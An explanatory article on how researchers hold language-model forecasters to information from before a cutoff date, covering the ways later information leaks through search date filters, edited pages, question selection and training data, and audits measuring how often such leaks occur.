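# Restricting a language model to information from before a chosen date

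## What it means to hold a model to a date

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text, and many models can also search the web and read files as they work. Researchers sometimes need a model to use only information from before a chosen date, called the cutoff date and often written t0. Most researchers who set a cutoff want to test forecasting on events whose outcomes they already know. Others want to find out whether a model could have made a discovery before people did, or to study the past as it looked at the time. Later information can reach a model in several ways, and no single control stops all of them.

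### The information available at t0

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks a model to forecast, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first official estimate of growth in UK gross domestic product (GDP) for April to June will exceed 0.6%. The question comes from FABench, a set of 287 forecasting questions, all posed as of 1 July, which Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. The 0.6% threshold is the growth rate that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) first published for January to March, in the May issue of its *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026).

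A forecaster on 1 July had a fair amount of evidence. ONS's monthly bulletin of 12 June 2026 reported that GDP fell by 0.1% in April but grew by 0.7% over the three months to April. Six days later, the Bank of England published *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026), the minutes of its interest-rate committee. Bank staff put underlying growth at about 0.2% in the first quarter and expected roughly the same in the second. This evidence made "no" more likely, but not certain.

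By then the quarter was over and all the activity that the figure measures had taken place, but the figure itself was not public. ONS's *GDP monthly estimate, UK* (2026) for May came out only on 16 July. In early August the ONS release page for the second-quarter estimate (2026) still carried the notice "This release is not yet published". ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026), published on 13 August, gave growth of 0.4%, so the answer to the question is no.

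Wang and colleagues define the information available at t0 as everything published before t0, regardless of when the events it describes occurred. The model is meant to be in the position of a forecaster on 1 July, who could use anything public by then, on any subject. The rule therefore excludes the GDP figure for May, which was published after t0 even though the month had already ended, and admits the Bank's expectation for a quarter that was still in progress when the Bank published it. The rule also excludes a page about the distant past if the page was published after t0.

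Nobody can go back and consult that record directly. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) represent the web as it was visible at time t as a separate set, and point out that any later test has to use an approximation of it. The methods differ in which approximation they use.

### Routes by which later information arrives

A leak is information from after the cutoff date that reaches the model, directly or by inference. Leaks have four main routes, and a different kind of restriction applies to each.

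| Route | What could arrive in the GDP example | What restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and pages | A later news report that mentions second-quarter growth | Time-sliced retrieval: search that returns only material public before t0 |
| Files and databases | A table of GDP figures downloaded in December | A data fence: controls outside the model that withhold later files and records |
| The test question | A threshold chosen by someone who knew the result | Rules for writing and selecting questions |
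| Knowledge in the weights | Training text that includes the August release | A model whose training text ends before t0 |

Search is the most obvious way for later information to reach the model. With the live web open, Chai and colleagues write, "the task collapses from forecasting into retrieval". A later page can help even if it is about something other than the question. Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026), a news agency report of 12 November on the third quarter, also mentions that the economy grew by 0.5% in the second. That is a revised figure, and the question asks about the first estimate, but a model that reads it can answer "no" with much more confidence than anyone had in July. Time-sliced retrieval tries to keep such pages away from the model. It may use a search engine's date filter, a frozen archive of pages saved at known times, or a screening filter, which is a second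 language model that reads live results and withholds the late ones.

Data files cause a less visible problem because statistical agencies revise their past figures. ONS raised its second-quarter figure to 0.5% on 30 September, in its *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026). The same release also revised older quarters, cutting growth in the second quarter of 2025 to zero from the 0.2% that ONS still reported in August. Someone who downloads the series in December and deletes every row after March 2026 therefore removes the answer but still gives the model numbers that did not exist on 1 July. A sound fence supplies the series as it stood at t0, which researchers call point-in-time data.

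A question can also give away its own answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 who uses only questions with known outcomes can include it because she has died. But a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can deduce the answer without knowing of her death, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. Restricting search doesn't prevent this, since the information lies in which questions the tester kept. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the tester could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. A threshold chosen with knowledge of the outcome can also hint at the answer. Wang and colleagues compute theirs by a fixed rule from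 values published before t0, which is why the GDP question uses 0.6% rather than a number close to the eventual 0.4%. They acknowledge that the writers of some other questions in the set could see the outcomes.

None of these controls affects what a model remembers from training. The forecasting company FutureSearch compares the model to a human trader, who cannot say what they would have done before the 2016 Brexit vote because they cannot selectively forget it. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* concludes that the practical solution is to ask about events after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text is said to end. The GDP question can be used this way with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has a stated training cutoff of April 2026. It could not be used with a successor trained on text from the autumn, so a set of questions goes out of date as new models appear.

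Developers publish a model's cutoff date to tell users when answers may be out of date, and Paleka and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. One check is to test the models without search. When Wang and colleagues did this, the best model scored only a little better than a constant forecast of 50%, which suggests that none of them knew many of the outcomes. For cutoff dates years in the past, testers must either tell a current model to disregard what it knows or use a model trained only on older text. FutureSearch credits the AI researcher Owain Evans with a proposal to train a model only on data up to 2019 and see what it makes of events like Covid-19.

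### Live tests and backtests

A tester can avoid all these problems by asking the model about future events, recording its forecasts and waiting for the outcomes. The outcomes cannot leak into such a live test because they do not exist yet. Paleka and colleagues call this approach the gold standard.

Testing a forecasting system on unresolved questions is slow. The GDP question would have taken six weeks to resolve, and the median FABench question has a horizon of 62 days. A developer who changes one part of the system would have to wait that long each time to learn whether the change helped. Systems tested in different months are also hard to compare, because they answer different questions and some months are easier to predict than others.

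A backtest asks a system about events that have already happened but allows it only earlier information, so its answers can be scored immediately. The method is standard in quantitative finance, where an analyst runs a trading rule over old prices and company accounts to see what it would have earned. FutureSearch notes that backtesting works cleanly there because a rule built on a fixed set of signals has no outside knowledge to remove. A language model, however, has general knowledge of the world and usually needs to read thousands of documents as well.

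Speed matters even more for improving a model than for grading it, because training by trial and error takes a great many scored forecasts. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides replayed past dates for both training and testing, with about 18.8 million news articles from March 2025 to May 2026. Replaying the past also allows practice on historical questions, which live testing cannot offer. Zou, Xiao and colleagues ask in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) how likely the collapse of the Soviet Union was from the viewpoint of 1980. People can no longer practise on that question because they know the outcome, but a model that had never read about it could.

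### Scoring a forecast

Most of this work reports results as a Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ a forecast probability and yᵢ its outcome. For the GDP question, where the outcome was "no", two forecasters might score as follows:

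- Forecast of 20%: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04
- Forecast of 70%: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% gets the best expected score by saying 20%. Some authors convert the score to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a constant 50% forecast scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

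A model that has seen the August release can answer 1% and score 0.0001. A few such answers are enough to distort an average, because the differences researchers care about are small.

### From dated news to the open web

Zou and colleagues built one of the first large tests of this kind. Their dataset, Autocast, combined 6,707 questions from public forecasting tournaments with more than 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date. A model could retrieve only articles published before a question closed or resolved. On true-or-false questions, the best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the human crowd. They also noted that sorting the news by date was not enough, because a model pre-trained on text from the test period would not truly be forecasting.

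Two years later, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, replaced the fixed collection with searches of commercial news services, limited to articles from before a "retrieval date" that represented the day of the forecast. Their test questions all opened on or after 1 June 2023, later than their models' training cutoffs. They spaced five retrieval dates between each question's opening and its scheduled close. Spacing them up to the day the question resolved would have revealed information about the answer, because a question like "will this happen by December?" resolves early only when the answer is yes.

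Their system reached a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. It would have taken little leakage to change the conclusion. If one question in six had leaked completely, and those questions had otherwise been of average difficulty, a system that scored 0.179 without leakage would have matched the crowd. Paleka and colleagues later found that at least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early in a way that let a forecaster who knew the test date deduce the answer. That is well below one in six, but it covers only one of the four routes for leakage.

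### Two ways to fail

A restriction fails if it lets in material from after the date or keeps out material from before it. The second error is known as over-blocking. Suppose an economist had published a note in June 2026 predicting growth of exactly 0.4%. A forecaster on 1 July was entitled to read it, but a filter that checks pages for the answer might well withhold it. Chai and colleagues acknowledge both errors in their own filter, which is given the answer. Wang and colleagues withhold any page whose timing remains unclear, and accept that this excludes some legitimate pages. A frozen archive also leaves out earlier material, because it contains only what someone saved.

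Leaks usually inflate a system's measured performance, while over-blocking usually lowers it by removing useful evidence. But over-blocking can also raise it. Paleka and colleagues describe an article that originally pointed towards the wrong outcome and that its publisher later updated with the right one. A filter discards the page because of the update, so the model is not misled by an article that a real forecaster would have read.

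Evidence about these failures comes in several forms. A documented case, such as a search that returned a page from after the cutoff date, proves that a leak can occur but gives no rate. To estimate a rate, researchers can run many searches through a date filter and count the late pages. A frozen archive prevents leaks by design if its capture dates are right, because text saved before t0 cannot report what came afterwards. Screening filters classify every page, so measuring their errors requires a sample of pages whose true status is known, to count how many are wrongly admitted or wrongly rejected. In a controlled comparison, researchers ask the same model the same questions with the restriction on, off or replaced by another. Chai and colleagues ran one on 61 questions. A fall in the score shows that the restriction removed something the model was using, but further evidence is needed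 to tell how much of that was later information and how much was legitimate.

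## How later information gets past a date limit: documented cases

The simplest way to limit a search tool to pages from before a chosen date is to add a date filter to an ordinary web search. On Google, for example, a tester adds "before:" and a date to the query. The search engine selects pages that it dates to before that day, ranks them, and lists them with titles and short extracts. A program then downloads the pages that the model requests. The filter affects only which pages qualify. The ranking, extracts and downloaded text all come from current software and the current web, so any of them can introduce later information. The question given to the model can also contain later information.

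Several of the clearest cases come from El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They examined what date-filtered searches returned for resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with the cutoff set at the day each question opened.

### Old pages with new text

One of their questions opened on 11 November 2021 and asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) before 2024. The date-filtered search returned a database of North Korean launches on the website of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The page first appeared in 2017, before the question opened, but its editors kept adding launches through 2023, so a model that read it would have found the answer.

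A date-limited search can let in later information when a page is downloaded, because the search engine attaches one date to each web address while the text at that address can change. Chai and colleagues describe this date as a heuristic, based on some combination of when the page was created, when the engine first indexed it and what dates appear on it. Yahoo Finance's table of past prices for Apple shares, for example, has a stable address and an old indexed date, but it extends to whatever day the reader requests. Editors can also update a news article with the outcome of the event it covers, and companies can restate their accounts. Paleka and colleagues cite Enron, which drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many data services no longer carry the original figures.

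In principle, later information can be kept out by filtering pages by their capture date, the day someone saved a copy, instead of their publication date. A copy of the missile database from 10 November 2021 cannot list a launch from 2022. This is easy for Wikipedia, which stores every revision with its time, so Wang and colleagues replace each Wikipedia page with its last revision before t0. For most other pages, this works only if someone saved a copy before t0.

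### New headlines beside an old article

For the same missile question, the filter also returned a 2016 article on nuclear deterrence in East Asia from The Cipher Brief, a security news site. The page's "related articles" section included a snippet about an ICBM launch in December 2023, which answers the question, although the article itself contained nothing from after the cutoff.

In this case the search engine had the right date, and nobody had rewritten the article. The problem is that many websites rebuild their pages for each visit and surround old text with current headlines, adverts and comments. A program that downloads the page collects these along with the old text.

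The direct fix is to remove this surrounding material before the model reads the page. Wang and colleagues strip out navigation and adverts, then use a language model to delete leftover blocks such as recommendation lists and live widgets. This also means that fewer legitimate old articles are blocked because of a new headline in the margin. It doesn't remove later changes to the main text. A saved copy of the page solves both problems, but only if it was saved before the cutoff. A copy of the 2016 article saved in January 2024 could well include the sidebar from January 2024.

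### Wrong and stale dates

As a second check, some testers read the publication or update date on each page and discard those dated after the limit. El Lahib and colleagues found a page that would pass this check too. It was retrieved for a question, opened on 18 November 2021, about whether another state would join NATO before 2024. The page, the Council on Foreign Relations' guide to candidates in the 2020 US election, gave 2020 as the year of its last update, but its text mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023, along with other facts from 2024.

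In a similar example, Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October. Paleka and colleagues already knew which name to search for. A model would first have to think of the group as a candidate, but once it did, the date filter would not have protected the test.

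More checks on the publisher's dates don't help when those dates are wrong. A capture date avoids the problem because the archive records it independently of the publisher. Paleka and colleagues also suggest searching only Wikipedia and news sources whose dates are clear and reliable, which excludes much of the web.

### What a page leaves out

A later page can reveal an outcome without mentioning it. The filter returned a CNN timeline of US-Iran conflict from 1951 to 2025 for the question "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?", which opened on 7 October 2021. El Lahib and colleagues found no mention of a war in the timeline, so a reader could reasonably infer that none had occurred.

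The strength of that inference depends on how complete the page is. Let p be the reader's initial probability of a war, and m the chance that the page would leave out a war that had happened. If the page mentions no war, the probability falls to:

P(war | no mention) = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability of a war is 10% before a page is read. If the page is a thorough timeline that would omit a war only 1% of the time, and it mentions none, the probability falls to about 0.1%, so there was almost certainly no war. If it is an ordinary article that would omit a war 70% of the time, the probability falls only to about 7%, so the omission is weak evidence. El Lahib and colleagues apply a similar distinction when they score leaks from 0 to 4. They count silence only in comprehensive or high-quality sources, and never score it above 3, because 4 means that a page reveals the answer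 directly.

The date filter should have excluded the timeline, whose web address contains "2025/06". A later check that looks only for statements of the answer would also miss it, because the timeline reveals the answer by leaving an event out. The page has to be excluded because of when it appeared, regardless of what it mentions. A frozen archive avoids this problem, since a timeline saved in October 2021 would list no war in 2022 whether or not one took place.

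### Extracts in the search results

A model may learn the answer without opening a page. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulation that replays the news day by day. One question was which country's skier would win silver in the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics. On the simulated date of 30 January, a model used the search service Brave to look up the favourites, with results limited to 1–30 January.

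Brave returned a page dated 9 January 2026 from a fan-written Olympics wiki, but the extract under its title placed the race on 8 February and listed the medallists: Breezy Johnson of the United States, Emma Aicher of Germany and Sofia Goggia of Italy. Presumably an editor had updated the wiki after the race. Unlike in the missile database case, the answer, Germany, was already in the list of results, so a control that inspects pages only when the model opens them would have acted too late. Goel and colleagues cite the case as a reason for using a local news archive instead.

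Chai and colleagues recorded a model relying on an extract in this way. The question was about the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 23 January 2026. The top search result showed a row of Yahoo Finance's price table, and the model copied the figure, 53,846.87, without visiting the page. The search had no date limit, so the case is not evidence against date filters, but it does show that a model can get an answer from an extract alone.

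Search extracts therefore need the same screening as full pages. Chai and colleagues screen both, because a harmless-looking title can lead to a page that contains the answer, and a date missing from the extract may appear in the full text. Wang and colleagues never show the model the search engine's titles, extracts or dates, all of which the engine generates today. Instead, they fetch and clean each page, then show the model an excerpt from the text that passed screening.

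### Ranking by what mattered later

Even if every page were old, unedited and free of sidebars, the selection of pages could still reveal later events. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in 2024, in response to claims that a forecasting system had reached superhuman accuracy. Suppose that Israel attacked Iran. Earlier articles that predicted the attack now look right and rank higher in search results, while many that predicted otherwise rank lower or disappear. A model that reads the top results therefore sees mostly the opinions that turned out to be correct, and it forecasts well even though no page contains a later fact. Using archived copies of the pages doesn't solve this if a present-day search engine chooses among them.

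Paleka and colleagues take up the hypothesis and add that search tools often use models trained on later text, which may have learned associations that did not exist at the cutoff. They ran a number of date-restricted searches to look for signs of this:

| Search | Date limit | What ranked highly |
|---|---|---|
| "jan 6" | Before 2020 | A misdated later page, then an article on how the US Electoral College works |
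| "wuhan" | Before December 2018 | Results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology |
| "October 7" | Before 2022 | Articles about conflict in the Middle East |
| "Yamal" | First half of 2022 | A fan-forum discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, then aged 14 |

For comparison, a search for "June 18" with the same date limit as the "October 7" search returned mostly results about the date in general. None mentioned the Battle of Waterloo, fought on 18 June 1815. The military results for "October 7" therefore seem less likely to be what a search for a calendar date would normally return.

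These searches suggest the effect but do not measure it. Paleka and colleagues chose terms that they knew had become famous, and they had no record of what the same searches would have returned at the time. Some results may not reflect later information. For example, US law sets 6 January as the day when Congress counts the electoral votes, so an old article on the Electoral College could match "jan 6" on its text alone. The misdated page at the top of that search is a clear leak, but it got through because of its wrong date, not because of the ranking. Paleka and colleagues describe the ranking examples as a strong hypothesis.

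The nearest thing to a measurement comes from a different kind of search called data discovery, in which a system looks for the tables and passages needed to answer a request. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that stores past queries with the documents each one returned, and ranks a document higher if similar queries had returned it. They froze the documents and the index, then ran each request both with only earlier queries available and with later queries available too. Both conditions allowed the same number of stored queries.

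Access to later queries raised the share of relevant items found in the top 100 by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points in all 12 combinations of dataset, query order and search method. Zhou and colleagues had constructed those query orders themselves, but they also found a gain of 2.72 points on technical questions arranged by their real timestamps. Using stored queries gave worse results than using none, and access to later queries made that harm look between a third and a half smaller than it was.

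Later activity can therefore change which old documents a system finds, even when every document stays the same. The size of the effect does not apply to web search, where rankings depend on much more than a query log. Zhou and colleagues also did not test forecasts.

A frozen archive removes this leak only if its search ranking also uses no later information. FutureSearch's tool RetroSearch restricts models to stored pages but ranks them using live Google search, and its developers acknowledge the possible leak. Paleka and colleagues propose ranking pages with either TF-IDF or an older embedding model instead. TF-IDF scores a page by how often it uses the query's words and how rare those words are elsewhere. An embedding model represents texts as lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. They warn that either method may find much less relevant material.

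Recent systems keep out later information in two ways. Wang and colleagues rank their archive with BM25, a word-matching formula, and calculate its word statistics only from documents that predate the cutoff date, t0. Goel and colleagues use an embedding model that finished training in mid-2025 for a simulation that begins in December 2025. This works because their cutoff is recent. With a 2015 cutoff, the same model would bring in ten years of later associations.

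### Questions chosen with the answers known

The answer to the question about Queen Elizabeth's 100th birthday could be inferred because only a "no" could have been settled by 2025. Often the bias is toward "yes" instead. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", from the dataset of Halawi and colleagues, who kept questions that had resolved by January 2024. A "no" could not be confirmed until 2036, so the question could be in the dataset only if the answer was "yes".

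The failure occurs when the tester discards unresolved questions, because this removes one of the two possible answers. This defect affects at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions. Paleka and colleagues report that it affects 10% or more of PROPHET, a set of questions resolved by August 2024 that Tao and colleagues published in 2025. They say they have no proof that the published scores would fall without such questions.

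Paleka and colleagues require that every possible answer to a question be verifiable by the time of the test. The question about UK growth meets this rule because the statistics office would have published a figure in August 2026, whatever the figure was. The Sudan question does not meet it until 2036. The rule reduces the number of usable questions, which are already in short supply for recent models.

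Questions written from news reports have a different bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. Daily Oracle, a set that Dai and colleagues generate from daily articles, includes the question "Will a body be found inside a trash can" on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a model that recognises the style can guess "yes". To test how much such shortcuts help, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones, without any documents. It chose the right answer up to 80% of the time on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%, where guessing gives 50%. Such a small model could hardly have been reasoning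 about the events, so most of its success on Daily Oracle probably came from the wording.

Sometimes a question's own text contains the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models write questions from about 248,000 news articles for the OpenForesight training set. Although they told the models not to reveal the answers, more than 40% of the questions that passed selection contained the exact answer in the question, its background or its resolution rules. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the answer string caught the rest, but a string search cannot catch hints that use other words.

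Chandak and colleagues also tested whether the editing helped by training the same model separately on 30,000 unfiltered questions and on 30,000 questions edited to remove leaks. Its forecasting got worse with the unfiltered questions and improved with the edited ones. They suggest that the model learned from the unfiltered questions to look for shortcuts, which did not help on clean questions.

The way testers select questions can also favour those that the archive already answers. Wang and colleagues point to Hindcast, a 2026 test built from past prediction markets and Reddit posts. It keeps only markets where posts from before the close strongly support the side that later won, so it drops those where the discussion favoured the losing side.

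Goel and colleagues found a related fault in the dates attached to questions. One draft question asked which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting about measles on 13 April 2026. The organisation named Mexico in January, and a model with web search dated the first strong public evidence for Mexico to 11 November 2025. A correctly dated archive would have given the model being tested this evidence from the start of the simulation. Even without a leak, the test would have counted looking up the answer as forecasting it. Goel and colleagues therefore move each question's resolution date to the earliest day on which someone could have inferred the answer with certainty, and drop the question if that day falls before the test period.

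A more general fix is to choose questions from what people could see at t0. Wang and colleagues select official releases from calendars published before the cutoff, and add prediction markets that were open that day. A second model then checks that each question they generate was still open at t0 and reveals nothing published later.

### From single cases to rates

These cases show that a date filter can let later text through, but not how often. El Lahib and colleagues picked their cases as illustrations, and two of the four come from the same question about North Korea. A model also might not have found a late page among a hundred results, or might not have changed its forecast after reading it. In El Lahib and colleagues' full audit, at least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

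## Audits of search-engine date filters

Search engines' date filters were unreliable long before anyone used them to test language models. Lewandowski (2004), in *Date‐restricted queries in web search engines*, tested date-limited searches on Google, Yahoo and Teoma and found that they did not work properly on any of the three. Two decades later, Paleka and colleagues found that filters still let through pages from after the chosen date, and El Lahib and colleagues were the first to count such pages on a large scale.

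### How the audit worked

El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. For each one, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries based on the question's title and background. The team ran these queries on Google with the "before:" operator and on DuckDuckGo with its date-range filter, using the day the question opened as the cutoff. They then downloaded about 100 different pages per question. DuckDuckGo gave usable results for 389 of the questions. They collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo.

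That is far too many to read by hand, so they used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, as a judge. For each page, the judge received the text, the question, its resolution rules, its actual outcome and the cutoff date. It looked for information that was not public at the cutoff and scored it from 0 to 4 by how much it helped to answer the question. The judge's instructions illustrated the scale with an invented question, with a cutoff of January 2021, about whether countries X and Y would ratify a treaty by 2024:

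| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing later, or nothing relevant | A 2024 copyright notice |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
| 2 | Weak signal | Country X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | Major signal, or an answer to part of the question | Country X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | Direct answer | An official 2024 registry says that country Y is not eligible to ratify |

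Each page received the score of its most revealing item. If a page was longer than 7,680 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 6,000 English words, the judge saw only extracts. A program split the page into 256-token pieces and kept up to 30, chosen to be relevant without repeating each other. The scores therefore don't reflect any leaks in the discarded pieces.

### How much got through

About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff date (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo). In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only Google, El Lahib and colleagues reported how many pages received each score. Most of the pages with later information (8,319 of 12,903) scored 0, which means that information was unrelated to the question.

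| Score | Google pages | Google questions with at least one such page | DuckDuckGo questions with at least one such page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4,584 (11.8%) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | 3,222 (8.3%) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | 1,214 (3.1%) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 457 (1.2%) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Serious leaks affected more questions with DuckDuckGo, even though it returned about ten fewer pages per question and almost the same share of its pages contained later information.

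Direct answers were rare among pages but common among questions, because each question had about 100 chances to turn one up. Let p be the chance that a single page reveals the answer, and suppose that the pages are independent of each other. The chance of at least one direct answer among 100 pages is then:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^100

If this equals 0.41, then p = 1 − 0.59^(1/100), or about 0.5%. One bad page in 200 is therefore enough to expose the answers to about two questions in five.

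The actual rate on Google was higher, at 1.2% of pages. If direct answers appeared independently across pages, that rate would have exposed about 69% of questions instead of 41%. The difference arises because direct answers cluster, with the 457 pages belonging to about 161 questions, an average of nearly three each. This is expected, since an event that many websites cover is likely to turn up in many updated pages and sidebars.

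Few forecasting systems read 100 pages per question. A model that read ten of these pages at random would see a direct answer on at most 12% of questions (10 × 1.2%). The actual share could be higher, because models open the pages that look most relevant, and pages that contain the answer often look relevant.

### How reliable the judge was

To check the judge, two people scored 134 documents. Each scored a separate share and then reviewed the other's scores, and they discussed disagreements until they agreed. The judge's score matched theirs for 76.1% of the documents, counting 0 and 1 as the same score.

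Most of the mismatches were between neighbouring scores. El Lahib and colleagues measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each mismatch by the square of its size, so scoring a 0 as a 4 counts 16 times as much as scoring a 3 as a 4. The judge's kappa was 0.85. Its F1 score for direct answers, which combines the share of its 4s that were correct and the share of true 4s that it found, was 0.82.

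These results are good, but they probably make the judge look slightly better than it is. According to the team's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), the two annotators were authors of the paper. The team also used the same documents to check the judge's instructions while revising them, so the results don't show how well the judge works on new documents.

The 134 documents included at least 19 with each score, whereas only about one Google page in 85 scored 4. When a score is that rare, even a very low rate of false alarms matters. If the judge wrongly gave a 4 to 0.3% of the other pages, it would produce about 115 false direct answers, a quarter of the total. With about 100 pages per question, it would also mark a quarter of all questions as exposed even if nothing had leaked. A sample of 134 documents is too small to measure an error rate that low. The 41% figure is therefore less reliable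 than one would expect from the agreement scores, although the true figure would be higher if the judge missed leaks or never saw them because it read only extracts.

### Older and newer cutoffs

The share of pages with later information was much lower for recent cutoffs:

| Year of cutoff | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
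| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

El Lahib and colleagues attribute the fall to how long pages have had to change. A page from before a 2021 cutoff has had years to pick up edits and new sidebars, while a page from before a 2025 cutoff has had much less time. Both engines show the same pattern, which supports this explanation, though the questions also differed from year to year. More than half of the pages in the audit came from 2025 questions (none of the questions opened in 2024), so the overall figure of one third is too low for testing a model on older events.

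The table counts any later text, however trivial. A recent cutoff seems to reduce the amount of later text without making direct answers much rarer. Google returned 22,400 pages for the 2025 questions, which implies roughly 225 questions at about 100 pages each. The forecasting test described below used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 that had at least one direct answer, so at least 41% of the 2025 questions had one, about the same as in the audit as a whole.

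### The effect on forecasts

To test whether the leaks affected forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast those 93 questions several times, each time with a different selection of the Google pages. All the questions opened after the model's training cutoff.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
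| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the model did no better than with no pages, and barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. With the pages that scored 3 or 4, its mean Brier score fell by more than half. A median Brier score of 0.014 means that half of its forecasts were within about 12 percentage points of the outcome.

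The mean stayed well above the median because the model still made some large errors. Even with pages that directly answered the questions, its mean score was as bad as that of a forecaster who is certain of every answer and wrong on one in eight. This may be partly because the prompt said that the conditions for a "yes" had not yet been met and that the search results might be misleading, which could have led the model to discount pages that reported the outcome. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that adding the pages that scored 3 helped because they corroborated the direct answers. The difference between 0.129 and 0.108 could also be due to chance, since they report no margin of error.

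The fall from 0.242 to 0.108 is not the amount by which leaks inflate an average backtest. El Lahib and colleagues selected these questions because each had a direct leak, and in the leaky conditions they gave the model only leaky pages. A real system would have to find those pages among many others. For a rough idea of the effect on a whole test, suppose that the 41% of questions with direct answers improve by the full amount and the rest do not improve at all:

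0.41 × (0.242 − 0.108) ≈ 0.055

An inflation of 0.055 would still be serious. Halawi and colleagues' system, for example, trailed the human crowd by only 0.03.

Another weakness of the experiment is that the judge knew each outcome when it scored the pages. It may have mistaken some early articles that correctly predicted the outcome for later articles that reported it. The high-scoring pages would then include good predictions, which would help a forecaster even though those pages had leaked nothing. Using gpt-oss-120b as both judge and forecaster adds to the problem, as El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge, because the two may misread a page in the same way. The hand-scored documents suggest that such mistakes do not account for most of the effect, but a different judge that did not know the outcomes would give a cleaner estimate.

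El Lahib and colleagues did not test any repair, such as replacing live pages with archived copies. Others have since tried several.

### Other search services

No independent team appears to have repeated the audit on Google or DuckDuckGo, but developers of forecasting systems have checked the date limits of some other search services while testing their own work.

The closest comparison is Murphy's (2026) *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, which describes a forecasting agent that searched Brave with results limited to dates before the cutoff. A language model then examined all 2,272 results from one set of questions and judged 341 of them, or 15%, to be leaks, though nobody checked these verdicts by hand. That is about half the rate at which El Lahib and colleagues found later information on Google, but they counted any later text, including copyright notices, while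 Murphy's judge was supposed to ignore generic or scheduled dates. It did not always do so, and flagged one article because of a link to an update dated three days after the cutoff, which Murphy considers a false alarm.

Murphy also considered Perplexity, AskNews, Exa and Serper but rejected them because they either lacked reliable date filtering or returned only short extracts. Murphy gives no leak rates for them.

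In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimate a much lower rate for two unnamed commercial search services: 1.65% of results leaked despite date limits. The leaks came mainly from pages that had changed since publication.

They based their estimate on a language-model judge and 502 results that they checked by hand. The judge flagged 81 of these, but only 16 were real leaks, and it missed nine others. The judge also received only the extracts the services returned and the passages the forecaster cited, which exclude most of the sidebars and other clutter on a full page. This may explain part of the difference between this rate and the one for Google.

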